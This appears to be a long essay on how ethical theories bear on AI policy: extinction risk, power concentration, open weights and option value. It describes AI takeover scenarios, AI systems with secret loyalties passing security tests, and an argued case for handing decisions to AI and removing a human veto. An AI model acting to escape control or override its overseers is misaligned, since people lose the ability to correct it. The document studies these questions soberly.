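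People who care about extinction because it would kill everyone alive today may disagree with total utilitarians about which catastrophe to prevent first. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. If you count only people alive now, the second war is about 1% worse. If you also count everyone who could have lived later, it may be vastly worse, because survivors of the first war could rebuild.

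People who all want to avoid catastrophe can still disagree about which policies to fund. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first makes it harder to use AI to design a plague, and cuts the chance of a plague that kills 99% of people from 2% to 1%. The second makes it harder for AI systems to escape human control and kill everyone, and cuts the chance of that from 0.2% to 0.1%. Someone who counts only people alive today will choose the first, which saves about 79 million lives in expectation, compared with 8 million for the second. A total utilitarian who expects the survivors of a plague to recover, and who accepts the figure of 10³⁵ possible future lives, will choose the second, which saves 10³² lives in expectation.

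### Later and earlier generations

Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on later generations more than we realize. In *Death and the Afterlife* he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people to find this very distressing and to lose interest in many of their projects. A scientist, for example, might see little point in looking for a cancer treatment that is decades away. Scheffler's point is that much of what we do now seems worth doing only because we assume people will live after us, not that we should be kind to those people. This is why Leech, when he exempts egoists, adds that Scheffler thinks even they have to care.

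Scheffler's argument applies even to people who feel no duty to posterity, but it supports a fairly modest aim. The cancer researcher's work depends on there being patients in fifty years, and it isn't obvious that it would lose its point if humanity died out in fifty thousand. The distress also depends on people knowing that humanity will end. If an AI system killed everyone without warning, their projects would still fail, but nobody would experience the loss of purpose that Scheffler describes.

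Other philosophers appeal to the past. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord takes up Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born. He argues that we can't do anything in return for the people who left us farming, writing and medicine, but we can pass these on. Kaczmarek and Beard's *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* argues that letting humanity die out, even if everyone agreed to it, would wrong our forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. The paper is responding to some plausible views on which such a decision would wrong nobody.

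A sceptic will ask whether anyone can wrong the dead. Even if we can, any duty to them can't be to finish everything they started, because people have also made sacrifices for empires and faiths that we feel free to abandon. But a man who died building a sea wall to protect his town's children does seem to have a claim that we shouldn't drown them for no good reason. The living children have a much stronger claim not to be drowned, so the appeal to the past matters most in the unusual case in which everyone alive consents.

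### What contractualists object to

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve various psychological traumas. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because someone who never exists has no complaint and civilisation isn't a person.

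If she is right, contractualists would see nothing obviously wrong with extinction that people chose freely and that hurt nobody. This hardly matters for near-term AI policy, since an AI catastrophe would probably involve many deaths that nobody chose. But it does affect how contractualists view extinction relative to other disasters. They compare complaints one person at a time, and someone who will die in an AI catastrophe has much the same complaint whether it also kills a thousand other people or everyone else. That complaint is strong enough to rule out recklessness, but it doesn't make extinction a special case.

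Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, looks for a reason to keep humanity going other than maximising the number of happy lives ever lived. He contrasts that reason with the view that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right way to respond to that value. Someone who holds this view could care a great deal about human survival without thinking that a population of twenty billion would be twice as good as one of ten billion.

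Frick also discusses the intuition of neutrality, which is that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. This intuition is hard to maintain, though many people find it obvious. Suppose Ann exists at a well-being of 5, and we could add Bob at 2 or at 6. If adding Bob at either level leaves the world exactly as good as before, then the two worlds with Bob must be equally good. But the world with Bob at 6 is better, because Bob is better off in it and Ann is no worse off.

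Defenders can reply that adding Bob makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either. The philosopher John Broome objects that neutrality then becomes "greedy". Suppose that adding Bob at 6 also lowers Ann from 5 to 4. On the defenders' view, the new world may be neither better nor worse than the original, so Bob's existence, which was supposed to be neutral, has offset a real harm to Ann. Anyone who wants to say that only existing people matter has to deal with this problem, but giving up neutrality means having to explain why we needn't create as many happy people as we can.

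*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) disputes Frick and Finneron-Burns's shared view that the loss of future lives can't be what makes extinction wrong, because people can't have an interest in being brought into existence. If that view is mistaken, even a contractualist might have to count possible people. She would then have a much stronger reason to prevent extinction, and would have to decide how a possible person's complaint compares with a living person's.

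### Deontology without survivors

Some deontological principles seem to count against human survival. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) thinks that an AI system would be dangerous if it followed any of several standard versions of deontology.

One of these versions rests on the principle that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. This is why most people think a doctor may not kill one patient to save another. But parents who have a child create someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. Suppose that a child's life will contain 70 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. The total is +60 if we count them equally, but if harms count ten times as much as benefits, it is −30 and having the child is wrong. The argument therefore applies even to lives with more pleasure than pain, unless the pleasure outweighs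 the pain by a very large factor.

We could avoid the conclusion by counting harms only twice as much as benefits, which puts the child's life at +50. D'Alessandro worries that as the weights get closer to equal, the view starts to look like consequentialism. He also considers the argument that having a child imposes serious harms on someone who never consented to them. Seana Shiffrin, one of the philosophers he cites, thinks a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save his life, but not to give him an advantage such as an excellent memory. Having a child looks more like giving the man a better memory than saving his life, since nobody is in danger before they exist.

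Most people will take these arguments as evidence against the principles, as D'Alessandro expects. He says defenders of deontology needn't favour extinction, because they would probably doubt their theory if they became convinced that it permitted extinction. Even committed antinatalists rarely want anyone to kill people. David Benatar, the best-known of them, thinks it would be better if humanity died out, but only if this happened because people stopped having children, so he too can support the audit bill.

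Other deontologists deny that numbers matter at all. On a view associated with John Taurek, a million deaths are no worse than one, because each person suffers only her own death. Some philosophers with this view would use a weighted lottery to decide whom to save. D'Alessandro points out that if they could prevent either human extinction or the loss of half the population, the lottery would favor preventing extinction by only two to one. Taurek's view is an exception to premise 1, or very nearly one. Someone who holds it would still rather nobody died, but she has no more reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent a fatal car crash.

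D'Alessandro is mainly concerned with AI systems rather than people. Common sense, doubt or concern about what others would think usually stops a person from acting on an alarming conclusion, but he doesn't think we can rely on an AI system to stop. For example, a system might follow a rule to ensure that it never commits a serious wrong, now or in the future. If it thought that creating people was a serious wrong, and expected its users to make it help create 10²³ of them, it might decide to disable the ten billion people who could make it help. The example depends on a system that applies one theory rigidly, and systems that learn from a wide range of human judgements may be less likely to do that. But it shows how a developer could agree with everyone else that catastrophe is bad and still build a dangerous system by choosing the wrong ethical theory for it.

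### Suffering-focused views

A strict negative utilitarian thinks that only suffering counts, so she would regard a painless end to all sentient life as an improvement. People with milder suffering-focused views can value the lives of people who want to go on living and still conclude that they can do more good by working on something other than extinction risk.

Some argue that if humanity survives, our descendants may one day settle other planets, and that far more beings could then suffer than do today, even if most of our descendants' lives go well. A plague that killed everyone would prevent this, while one that killed almost everyone would probably only delay it. They conclude that, leaving aside the deaths themselves, someone whose main concern is to reduce future suffering gains little or nothing from preventing either plague.

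AI differs from other extinction risks because suffering might continue after AI caused human extinction. A powerful AI system that killed everyone could settle other planets, since more energy and material would help it achieve almost any goal. It might create minds that suffer, for example by running detailed simulations, and would have no reason to avoid this unless its designers had given it concern for suffering. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could therefore reduce suffering by preventing such a takeover.

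Suppose, for illustration, that a future without minds contains 0 units of suffering, a future under human control contains 10, and a future under a misaligned AI system contains 30. Preventing a plague that would end all human life raises expected suffering from 0 to 10, while preventing an AI takeover lowers it from 30 to 10. Someone who cared only about future suffering would therefore oppose preventing the plague but support preventing the takeover.

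However, alignment could go slightly wrong. An AI system that shared most human values but misunderstood one of them might create many minds because people value minds, and not notice that some were suffering. If such a near miss contained 120 units of suffering and alignment work had a 10% chance of ending in one, the expected total would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 120 = 21, which is better than 30. If the chance were 20%, the expected total would be 32, and the work would make things worse. So people with these views tend to favour alignment research that makes failures less terrible, such as work on keeping AI systems open to correction.

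None of this gives people with suffering-focused views a good reason to sabotage efforts to prevent plagues. Most people badly want humanity to survive, and a movement that worked against this would lose any chance of cooperation on the risks it cares about. Its members might also be wrong about ethics or the future. But premise 1 requires more than non-interference. On AI takeover, at least, people with suffering-focused views and total utilitarians probably do want many of the same things.

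### If the successors had good lives

If AI systems took over and replaced us, they might be conscious, enjoy their existence and do admirable things. Whether this would count as human extinction depends partly on what we mean by "human". In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers who discuss extinction use "humanity" in many different ways. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use "human" to include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On that definition, machines could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Two people could therefore sign the same statement against extinction but disagree about whether such a takeover would cause it.

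Total utilitarians have the most trouble here. Suppose people would eventually fill the reachable universe with 10³⁵ good lives, and AI systems, which need less room and energy, would fill it with twice as many equally good ones. The deaths of eight billion people would then be a tiny loss compared with the gain. A total utilitarian could reply that nobody knows whether such systems would feel anything. If she thought there was a 50% chance that they would, the two futures would have the same expected value, and at any lower probability she should prefer the human one. Her opposition to AI systems replacing people would then depend on the state of consciousness research. She could also say that people and AI systems might share the universe peacefully and lose very little. That is a good reason to aim for sharing, but it doesn't justify preferring human control if sharing fails.

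Most deontologists would call the takeover a monstrous crime whatever happened afterwards, since the AIs' later happiness wouldn't make it permissible to murder eight billion people. Contractualists would probably agree. As D'Alessandro explains T. M. Scanlon's theory, we must take into account the interests of future people who will actually exist, but merely possible people have no such interests. If we extend this to AI systems, those that will exist may have a claim to decent treatment, but none has a claim to be created, let alone a claim that we die to make room for it.

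Common-sense morality adds loyalty to humanity as a reason to avoid catastrophe. D'Alessandro describes a thought experiment by Bernard Williams in which kind, fair and far-sighted aliens conclude that our part of the universe will never be better until they remove us. If morality consisted only of impartial principles, and the aliens understood these better than we do, we would find it hard to say why we should resist. Williams thinks we should resist anyway, out of something like loyalty to humanity. D'Alessandro also cites Nick Bostrom, who considers an AI system that could turn all matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure. Bostrom would keep a small part of the universe for human beings even if that slightly reduced the total value, and he admits that this means not always putting morality first.

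Frick holds that humanity has final value, but whether a machine could carry it on depends on what "humanity" means. No machine can carry on a biological species, but one could perhaps carry on a tradition of thought, art and moral concern. The same question arises about our forebears, since the man who built the sea wall might not have thought his sacrifice worthwhile if only machines lived in the town.

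The views disagree even more if nobody dies. If AI systems took permanent control, cured most diseases, kept everyone comfortable and ignored our votes, someone who counts only the well-being of people alive now might welcome it. For total utilitarians, it would depend on what the systems did with the rest of the universe. Many deontologists and contractualists would object that people have a right to govern themselves, and most people who hold no ethical theory would probably feel that we had lost something important. So on some views, permanent loss of human control would be bad only if it had other bad effects.

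Policymakers in the next few years can't ensure that an AI takeover would be gentle. An AI system that escapes human control might be kind, cruel or indifferent, and people would find out too late to do anything about it. D'Alessandro argues that if we hand power to an AI system because it seems morally admirable, our confidence in it can't exceed our confidence that we chose the right moral rules, trained the system to follow them, and gave it the ability to apply them correctly and to approximate the right answer when it can't. If each of these four conditions had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 66%. Even a total utilitarian who would welcome a future run by the right AI systems therefore has good reason to oppose an accidental takeover by the systems that exist in 2028.

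### Whether prevention comes first

Premise 1 therefore holds for the kind of AI catastrophe that people usually worry about, in which a system nobody can control kills a great many people. Strict negative utilitarians might dissent if they expected less suffering afterwards, and Taurekians would be lukewarm. People with any of the other views on the list have reason to prevent it, but they agree much less about how important this is compared with everything else a government could do. Mogensen argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone who is confident that human survival is good must ask how good it is, because the answer may determine how much weight to give reducing extinction risk relative to other priorities.

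Common-sense morality also allows people to pursue their own important projects even when something else would do more good from an impartial point of view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* notes. A cellist who agrees that extinction would be terrible may keep playing the cello rather than work to prevent it. It's less clear that this freedom extends to governments, which don't have personal projects. But officials have special duties to their own citizens, and they could reasonably think that these include providing hospitals and schools as well as protection from catastrophe.

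How much the disagreement matters depends on how much a policy would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose a rule would lower that risk by one in a billion. For someone who counts only people alive now, that is worth 8 lives in expectation, so she would rather pass a road safety bill that saved 9. For a total utilitarian who accepts the figure of 10³⁵ future lives, the rule is worth 10²⁶ lives, far more than any road safety bill could save. Now suppose the rule would lower the risk by one in a hundred. Even counting only the living, it is then worth 80 million lives, and both people would put it ahead of almost any other bill. They can therefore agree on what comes first if AI is dangerous enough and the rule works well enough. If the rule removes only a tiny risk, legislators have to decide whether to count people who might exist in a million years.

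## Keeping power distributed

A government that put preventing AI catastrophe ahead of almost everything else would probably ask for a lot of power to do it. Anyone who also accepts premise 2, that power should stay distributed, has to decide how much of that power to grant.

Power here includes control of governments, control of the leading AI systems, and wealth. A country can distribute one of these but not another. For example, it could hold free elections while a single company ran the AI that its ministries, banks and newspapers depended on. It also matters who shares the power. If the United States and China each put all AI development under one state agency, power might stay balanced between the two countries but would become more concentrated inside each of them.

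Ten people can hold a power jointly, so that nothing happens unless they all agree, or separately, so that each of them can use it alone. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of wanting to do something terrible. If they hold the power separately, the chance that at least one of them does it is about 9.6%. If they hold it jointly, the chance is one in a hundred quintillion. The joint figure is unrealistically low because people talk each other into things, but the gap explains why distributing power makes everyone safer in some cases and less safe in others. It tends to be safer when the power is held jointly, as when members of a parliament make laws, and less safe when it is held separately, as when many people can download the same hacking tool.

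### Why each view favours it

Utilitarians want power distributed because people who hold it make mistakes and abuse it. If three officials each judge correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. A single ruler has no colleagues to outvote his mistakes, and he may not be trying to judge correctly. Total utilitarians also worry that advanced AI could keep a bad ruler or his chosen successors in place for centuries. People with suffering-focused views worry most that a ruler might be cruel.

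Many deontologists and republican political philosophers object to domination itself. The republicans think a person is unfree if someone else could interfere in her life whenever he liked, even if he never does. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master, whose life may be pleasant but only because the master allows it. Someone whose job, savings and medical care all depended on the goodwill of one AI company would be in a similar position, however well the company treated her.

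A contractualist would ask what people without power could reasonably reject. A president who answers to courts and voters loses some freedom to act. A citizen whose president answers to nobody could lose her home or her life and have nowhere to appeal, so she has the stronger complaint. But contractualists also have to consider someone who would die in a disaster because no authority was strong enough to stop it. That person's complaint is at least as strong as the citizen's.

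Common-sense morality includes a distrust of unchecked rulers that comes more from experience than from theory. Even small clubs have someone other than the treasurer check the accounts. But most people also accept emergency powers in wartime, and many admire strong leaders, so their distrust is conditional.

### The price of concentration

A utilitarian has reason to keep power distributed because of what people might do with concentrated power. Someone who objects to domination also has reason to, because she thinks unchecked power is bad even if whoever holds it behaves well. The two will support the same policies until concentrating power starts to look safer than distributing it.

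Suppose that several competing developers would bring a 10% chance of AI catastrophe and a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, while a single project would bring a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of tyranny. If each outcome counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 12 with competing developers and 9 with the single project, so a utilitarian should choose the single project. Someone who objects to domination might add a loss of 5 for living under a project that nobody can check, whatever it does. This raises the single project's expected loss to 14, so she would prefer competition. She would choose the single project only if competition brought more than a 12% chance of catastrophe, while the utilitarian would choose it at anything above 7%. Someone who thinks that nobody may dominate others, whatever the alternative, would reject the single project however likely catastrophe was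 under competition.

The utilitarian's support for distributed power therefore depends on the evidence, much as Jack's support for whales depended on the tourists. If she became convinced that a ruler or AI system would govern well and was very unlikely to change, she would have little reason to insist on checks.

Someone can object to domination in itself and still accept some trade-offs. Philip Pettit, a leading figure in the revival of republicanism, is also a consequentialist, and he treats freedom from domination as something to promote. A republican of his kind could accept a powerful emergency authority if it would prevent much worse domination later. A deontologist who honours the same value would still refuse to set up the authority, unless she thought a large enough disaster could override her principle.

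### AI-enabled coups

Someone who wants to seize a country today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to obey illegal orders, civil servants have to keep working, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for this help, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

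A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build systems secretly loyal to himself, such as military robots that pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people in a company or a government might have exclusive access to systems far better than any human at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. They could use these systems to gain power gradually until nobody could stop them.

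Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army buys its robots from three companies, an executive who has built a secret loyalty into one company's robots still has to defeat the robots from the other two.

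People with any of the main ethical views have reason to support these safeguards. The safeguards also seem to help with both catastrophe and power, unlike the state agency, which scored well on catastrophe but badly on power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other humans to control them. A misaligned system could then take the power for itself.

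In practice, a utilitarian has about as much reason as anyone to want safeguards against a coup. She could in principle welcome a coup by somebody wise and kind, but people who want to rule without checks are unlikely to be wise and kind.

Sharing the most capable systems is the safeguard most likely to divide people. If five agencies each have a copy of a powerful hacking system, they can defend themselves against one another, but thieves also have five places to steal it from. Requiring two agencies to approve each use would help because no agency could use the system alone, but it wouldn't prevent misuse of a leaked copy.

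### A vulnerable world

Some technologies might give individuals a destructive power that nobody could make them share. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments could not have removed every battery and pane of glass. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have not drawn one yet because we have been lucky.

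He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things, no institution can reliably solve the hardest problems of cooperation between states, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

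Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this undeterrable group, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city, punishing them afterwards would be useless, and the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and an officer steps in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. It would also need strong global governance, because somebody could release the plague in a country that refused to take part.

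A utilitarian would judge how much surveillance this justifies mostly by how likely the hypothesis is to be true and how likely rulers are to abuse the system. Bostrom suggests that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A utilitarian might support this too. Most deontologists would say the hundred have a right not to be jailed, and those who allowed an exception would want far more evidence first. Republicans are in a difficult position, because a person is at other people's mercy both when the state watches everything she does and when any of 8,000 strangers could blow up her city.

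Bostrom's partial solution is "structured transparency", which means designing a surveillance system that works only with permission from several independent parties and shows each official only what she needs. In effect, people who could each cause destruction on their own would lose that power, and several parties would share the power to watch them. Bostrom concedes that building such a system in advance, even without using it fully, creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". But he replies that a careful system built in calm times might still lower the overall risk of totalitarianism if the alternative is a careless one built in a panic.

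Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He thinks it counts in favour of surveillance and global governance, but he gives no overall verdict on either, so he is not endorsing the Panopticon. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether we must assume that technology will keep advancing. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The small number of people who want a catastrophe is reassuring if a weapon takes a hundred skilled people to build, because they would have to find one another, but much less so if one person can build it at home.

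In the meantime, Bostrom recommends narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology labs and closer tracking of dangerous materials. He has also suggested having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting everyone buy a machine to make it. People who disagree about the Panopticon could support all of these measures, because they give officials power over a small area of activity and leave most people alone. But Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers, and the same people may not agree on what to do if the measures fail. They would disagree in a similar way about the inspections and monitoring needed to enforce a worldwide pause.

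### One project or several

The choice between one AI project and several is closer to a decision that governments might face. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a de facto world government without anybody planning it, if AI then improved fast enough. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

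Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a tentative case for a single project run by a coalition of democracies. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and members would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project. With no close rivals, the project could slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. The proposal is meant to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence. It would distribute power more widely than a project run by the American government alone, but less widely than several regulated private companies would.

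The voting rules show how hard it is to measure a share of power. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so it could make them alone and the other eight founders would have no power over them. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would then need the support of at least five other founders, but it could still block any proposal.

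The proposal also includes physical safeguards. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two-thirds of them agreed. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If each leader could use the switches alone, any one of them could stop the AI, but running it would still require joint agreement. That would suit someone who feared both tyranny and catastrophe, provided the switches still worked when a country had sent soldiers to guard its data centres.

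Forethought admits that this group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. The girl in the village in Azerbaijan would bear her share of the risk. Her country would get about 0.03% of the equity for free if every country qualified, but a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. A contractualist would take her complaint seriously but would have to compare it with her complaint against the realistic alternatives. If the main alternative is that the United States decides everything, she may have more reason to reject that.

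An earlier Forethought note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), leans the other way on a narrower question. It finds the overall effect of merging Western projects very unclear, but tentatively guesses that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. It also questions the safety benefit, because teams inside one project might still race each other, regulation could slow down rival companies without merging them, and rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems. However, *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about a single project, grants that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

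Much of this dispute is about facts. If a single project would hardly reduce racing, almost everyone should prefer several, whatever their ethical views. If it would greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe, almost everyone except the absolutists should prefer one. People with different ethical views disagree about the cases in between, and the real choice may well be one of these, since nobody can estimate the risks to within a few percentage points.

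### Open model weights

Governments are already arguing about open model weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A company that keeps the weights private can screen customers' requests and close the accounts of those who misuse the model, but it loses both controls once it publishes the weights, and it cannot take them back.

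According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the possible difference as "free yeomen" versus "corporate serfs". This resembles the republican objection to the kind master, since a company that rents out a model can change its rules or withdraw it. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* extends the point to countries, which could lose an important capability overnight if a foreign government cut them off.

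In July 2026 companies including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed a letter supporting open models. OpenAI joined later, and the letter eventually had nearly 150 signatories. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to ban open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports. But he wants to stop sales of powerful chips to Chinese AI companies and ban industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. Both sides say they want to keep power from becoming concentrated, but the signatories are mostly worried about a few companies and Amodei about a few governments.

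Both positions also suit the businesses that hold them. Hindustan Times notes that Nvidia gains from having many small builders who all need chips, and that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already have plenty of computing power. This is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but not to reject them.

The safety worry about publishing a model's weights is that thousands of people can then run the model separately, without a company supervising them. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models are four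 to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year after a closed model first gains a dangerous hacking ability to prepare for an open model that has it too.

An American ban alone would do little to widen the gap, because most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin concludes that the United States should make safer open models of its own. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban. China's policy could also change. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that President Xi urged a conference in July to encourage open source, but suggests that limits may now be necessary.

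Open weights may also distribute less power than their supporters hope. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that month, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take 2.8 terabytes of memory, well over a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. Universities, companies and governments can run a model of that size without depending on its maker, but most individuals would have to rent a computer to run it. Smaller open models run on personal devices.

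People with all the main ethical views would probably vote for a law that required developers to test each model and let them publish its weights only if it lacked dangerous abilities. The law would distribute the benefits of most models and hold back the few that could do great harm. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, the law would forbid the models that people most want.

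At that point a utilitarian would compare the attacks that open models make possible with those they help defenders stop. A contractualist would compare the harm to a patient whose hospital hackers have shut down with the harm to a small firm that has to pay more for AI, and would probably side with the patient. A republican would find domination on both sides. Someone with common-sense views might ask whether the model is more like a kitchen knife or a machine gun, and people who agree on how the law should treat each could still disagree about which one the model resembles.

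### Whether humans should keep the final say

All these policies leave power with some group of people. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The author, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, expects AI could be more virtuous than people, better at judging difficult questions, and quick enough to deal with very fast technological change. The right systems would be reflective, meaning they would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their values in response.

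The essay sets demanding conditions for letting AI systems take over most decisions. People would need strong evidence that the systems were not secretly scheming. The systems would need to be vastly more intelligent than people, be good at philosophy, have stable preferences and not want to lock in their current values. They would also need to have done well at less important tasks, such as running a company.

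The obvious objection to handing power to AI is that it would take self-government away from humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could disenfranchise far more beings than it protects. One way to hand over power would be to give digital minds political rights and let them gradually outnumber humans. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that the value of democratic participation is instrumental, and compares handing power to AI with electing representatives.

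A utilitarian who accepted the factual claims would find this hard to reject. Someone who objects to domination in itself would reply that voters can dismiss their representatives. Bentham's Bulldog does suggest a legal process for taking power back, at least if the handover comes early. But if AI systems ran the courts and were far cleverer than anyone who wanted to remove them, the process might work only when they allowed it, and humans would then be in the position of the slave with the kind master.

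A contractualist would ask who has the stronger complaint, a human who lost her vote or a digital mind that humans mistreated. If digital minds can suffer, the mistreated one probably has the stronger complaint. But that supports laws against mistreating digital minds, and perhaps giving them a vote, more clearly than it supports letting them make most of the decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues against letting humans keep a veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison works well when everyone agrees on the goal and knows who the experts are, as in chess, where the aim is to win and Carlsen's results show his skill. But people disagree about the aim of politics, and they have no similar record of results for deciding which AI system is the best moral philosopher.

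To prevent a small group from using the handover to seize power, the essay suggests acting only on plans that AI systems from several leading companies all accept. Power would then be shared, but how much this helped would depend on how independent the systems were. Systems trained on similar text with similar methods could easily make the same mistake, which would make their agreement weak evidence that a plan was sound.

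The essay is about whether to hand over power rather than when, but it also bears on laws that legislatures could pass soon. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the argument counts against efforts to make it harder for AI to make governmental decisions. Suppose a bill would require a human official to approve every decision to imprison someone or start a war. A person persuaded by the essay could vote for the bill because today's systems don't meet the conditions, but she would want it to expire, whereas a republican who thinks people should always be able to overrule whoever governs them would want the requirement in the constitution.

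## Preserving options

Premise 3 of the convergence argument, probably the one that sounds most sensible, is that every ethical view favours choices people can revise. For example, if the requirement for human approval turned out to be a mistake, people could let an ordinary law expire but would struggle to remove the same rule from a constitution. But keeping a choice open means leaving it to whoever is around later, and people disagree about whether that is worth the delay.

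### Option value and lock-in

Few things short of extinction are impossible to reverse in principle, so whether something is locked in, or practically irreversible, usually depends on how hard it would be to reverse and who could prevent that. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), written partly with Fin Moorhouse, gives space settlement as an example. The first settlers might take essentially all the resources that anyone will ever reach, and could keep them if solar systems are easy to defend.

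AI could also make ordinary institutions last much longer. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, Bentham's Bulldog worries that people will use AI to preserve today's values, and points out that we would not want an ancient civilisation to have preserved its own.

Economists have a formal account of why keeping a choice open can be valuable. Arrow and Fisher developed it for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. For example, clearing a forest for farming can't be undone, so leaving it standing for now keeps both options open.

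The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, works through a case like this, in which a forest may contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Leaving it alone now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. A government that waits to find out can keep the forest if the information is there and clear it if not. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, while committing now to keep the forest forever is worth 190. The option value of waiting is therefore 40, as long as clearing the forest at once is worth no more than 190.

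*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) shows that option value in this model is never negative, because someone who has learned more can still do what she would have done anyway. It is positive only if she learns something by waiting. The proof also assumes that whoever decides later has the same aims as whoever waits. That is reasonable for a landowner, but a government that leaves a moral question to the next century can't rely on it.

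### Two moral views

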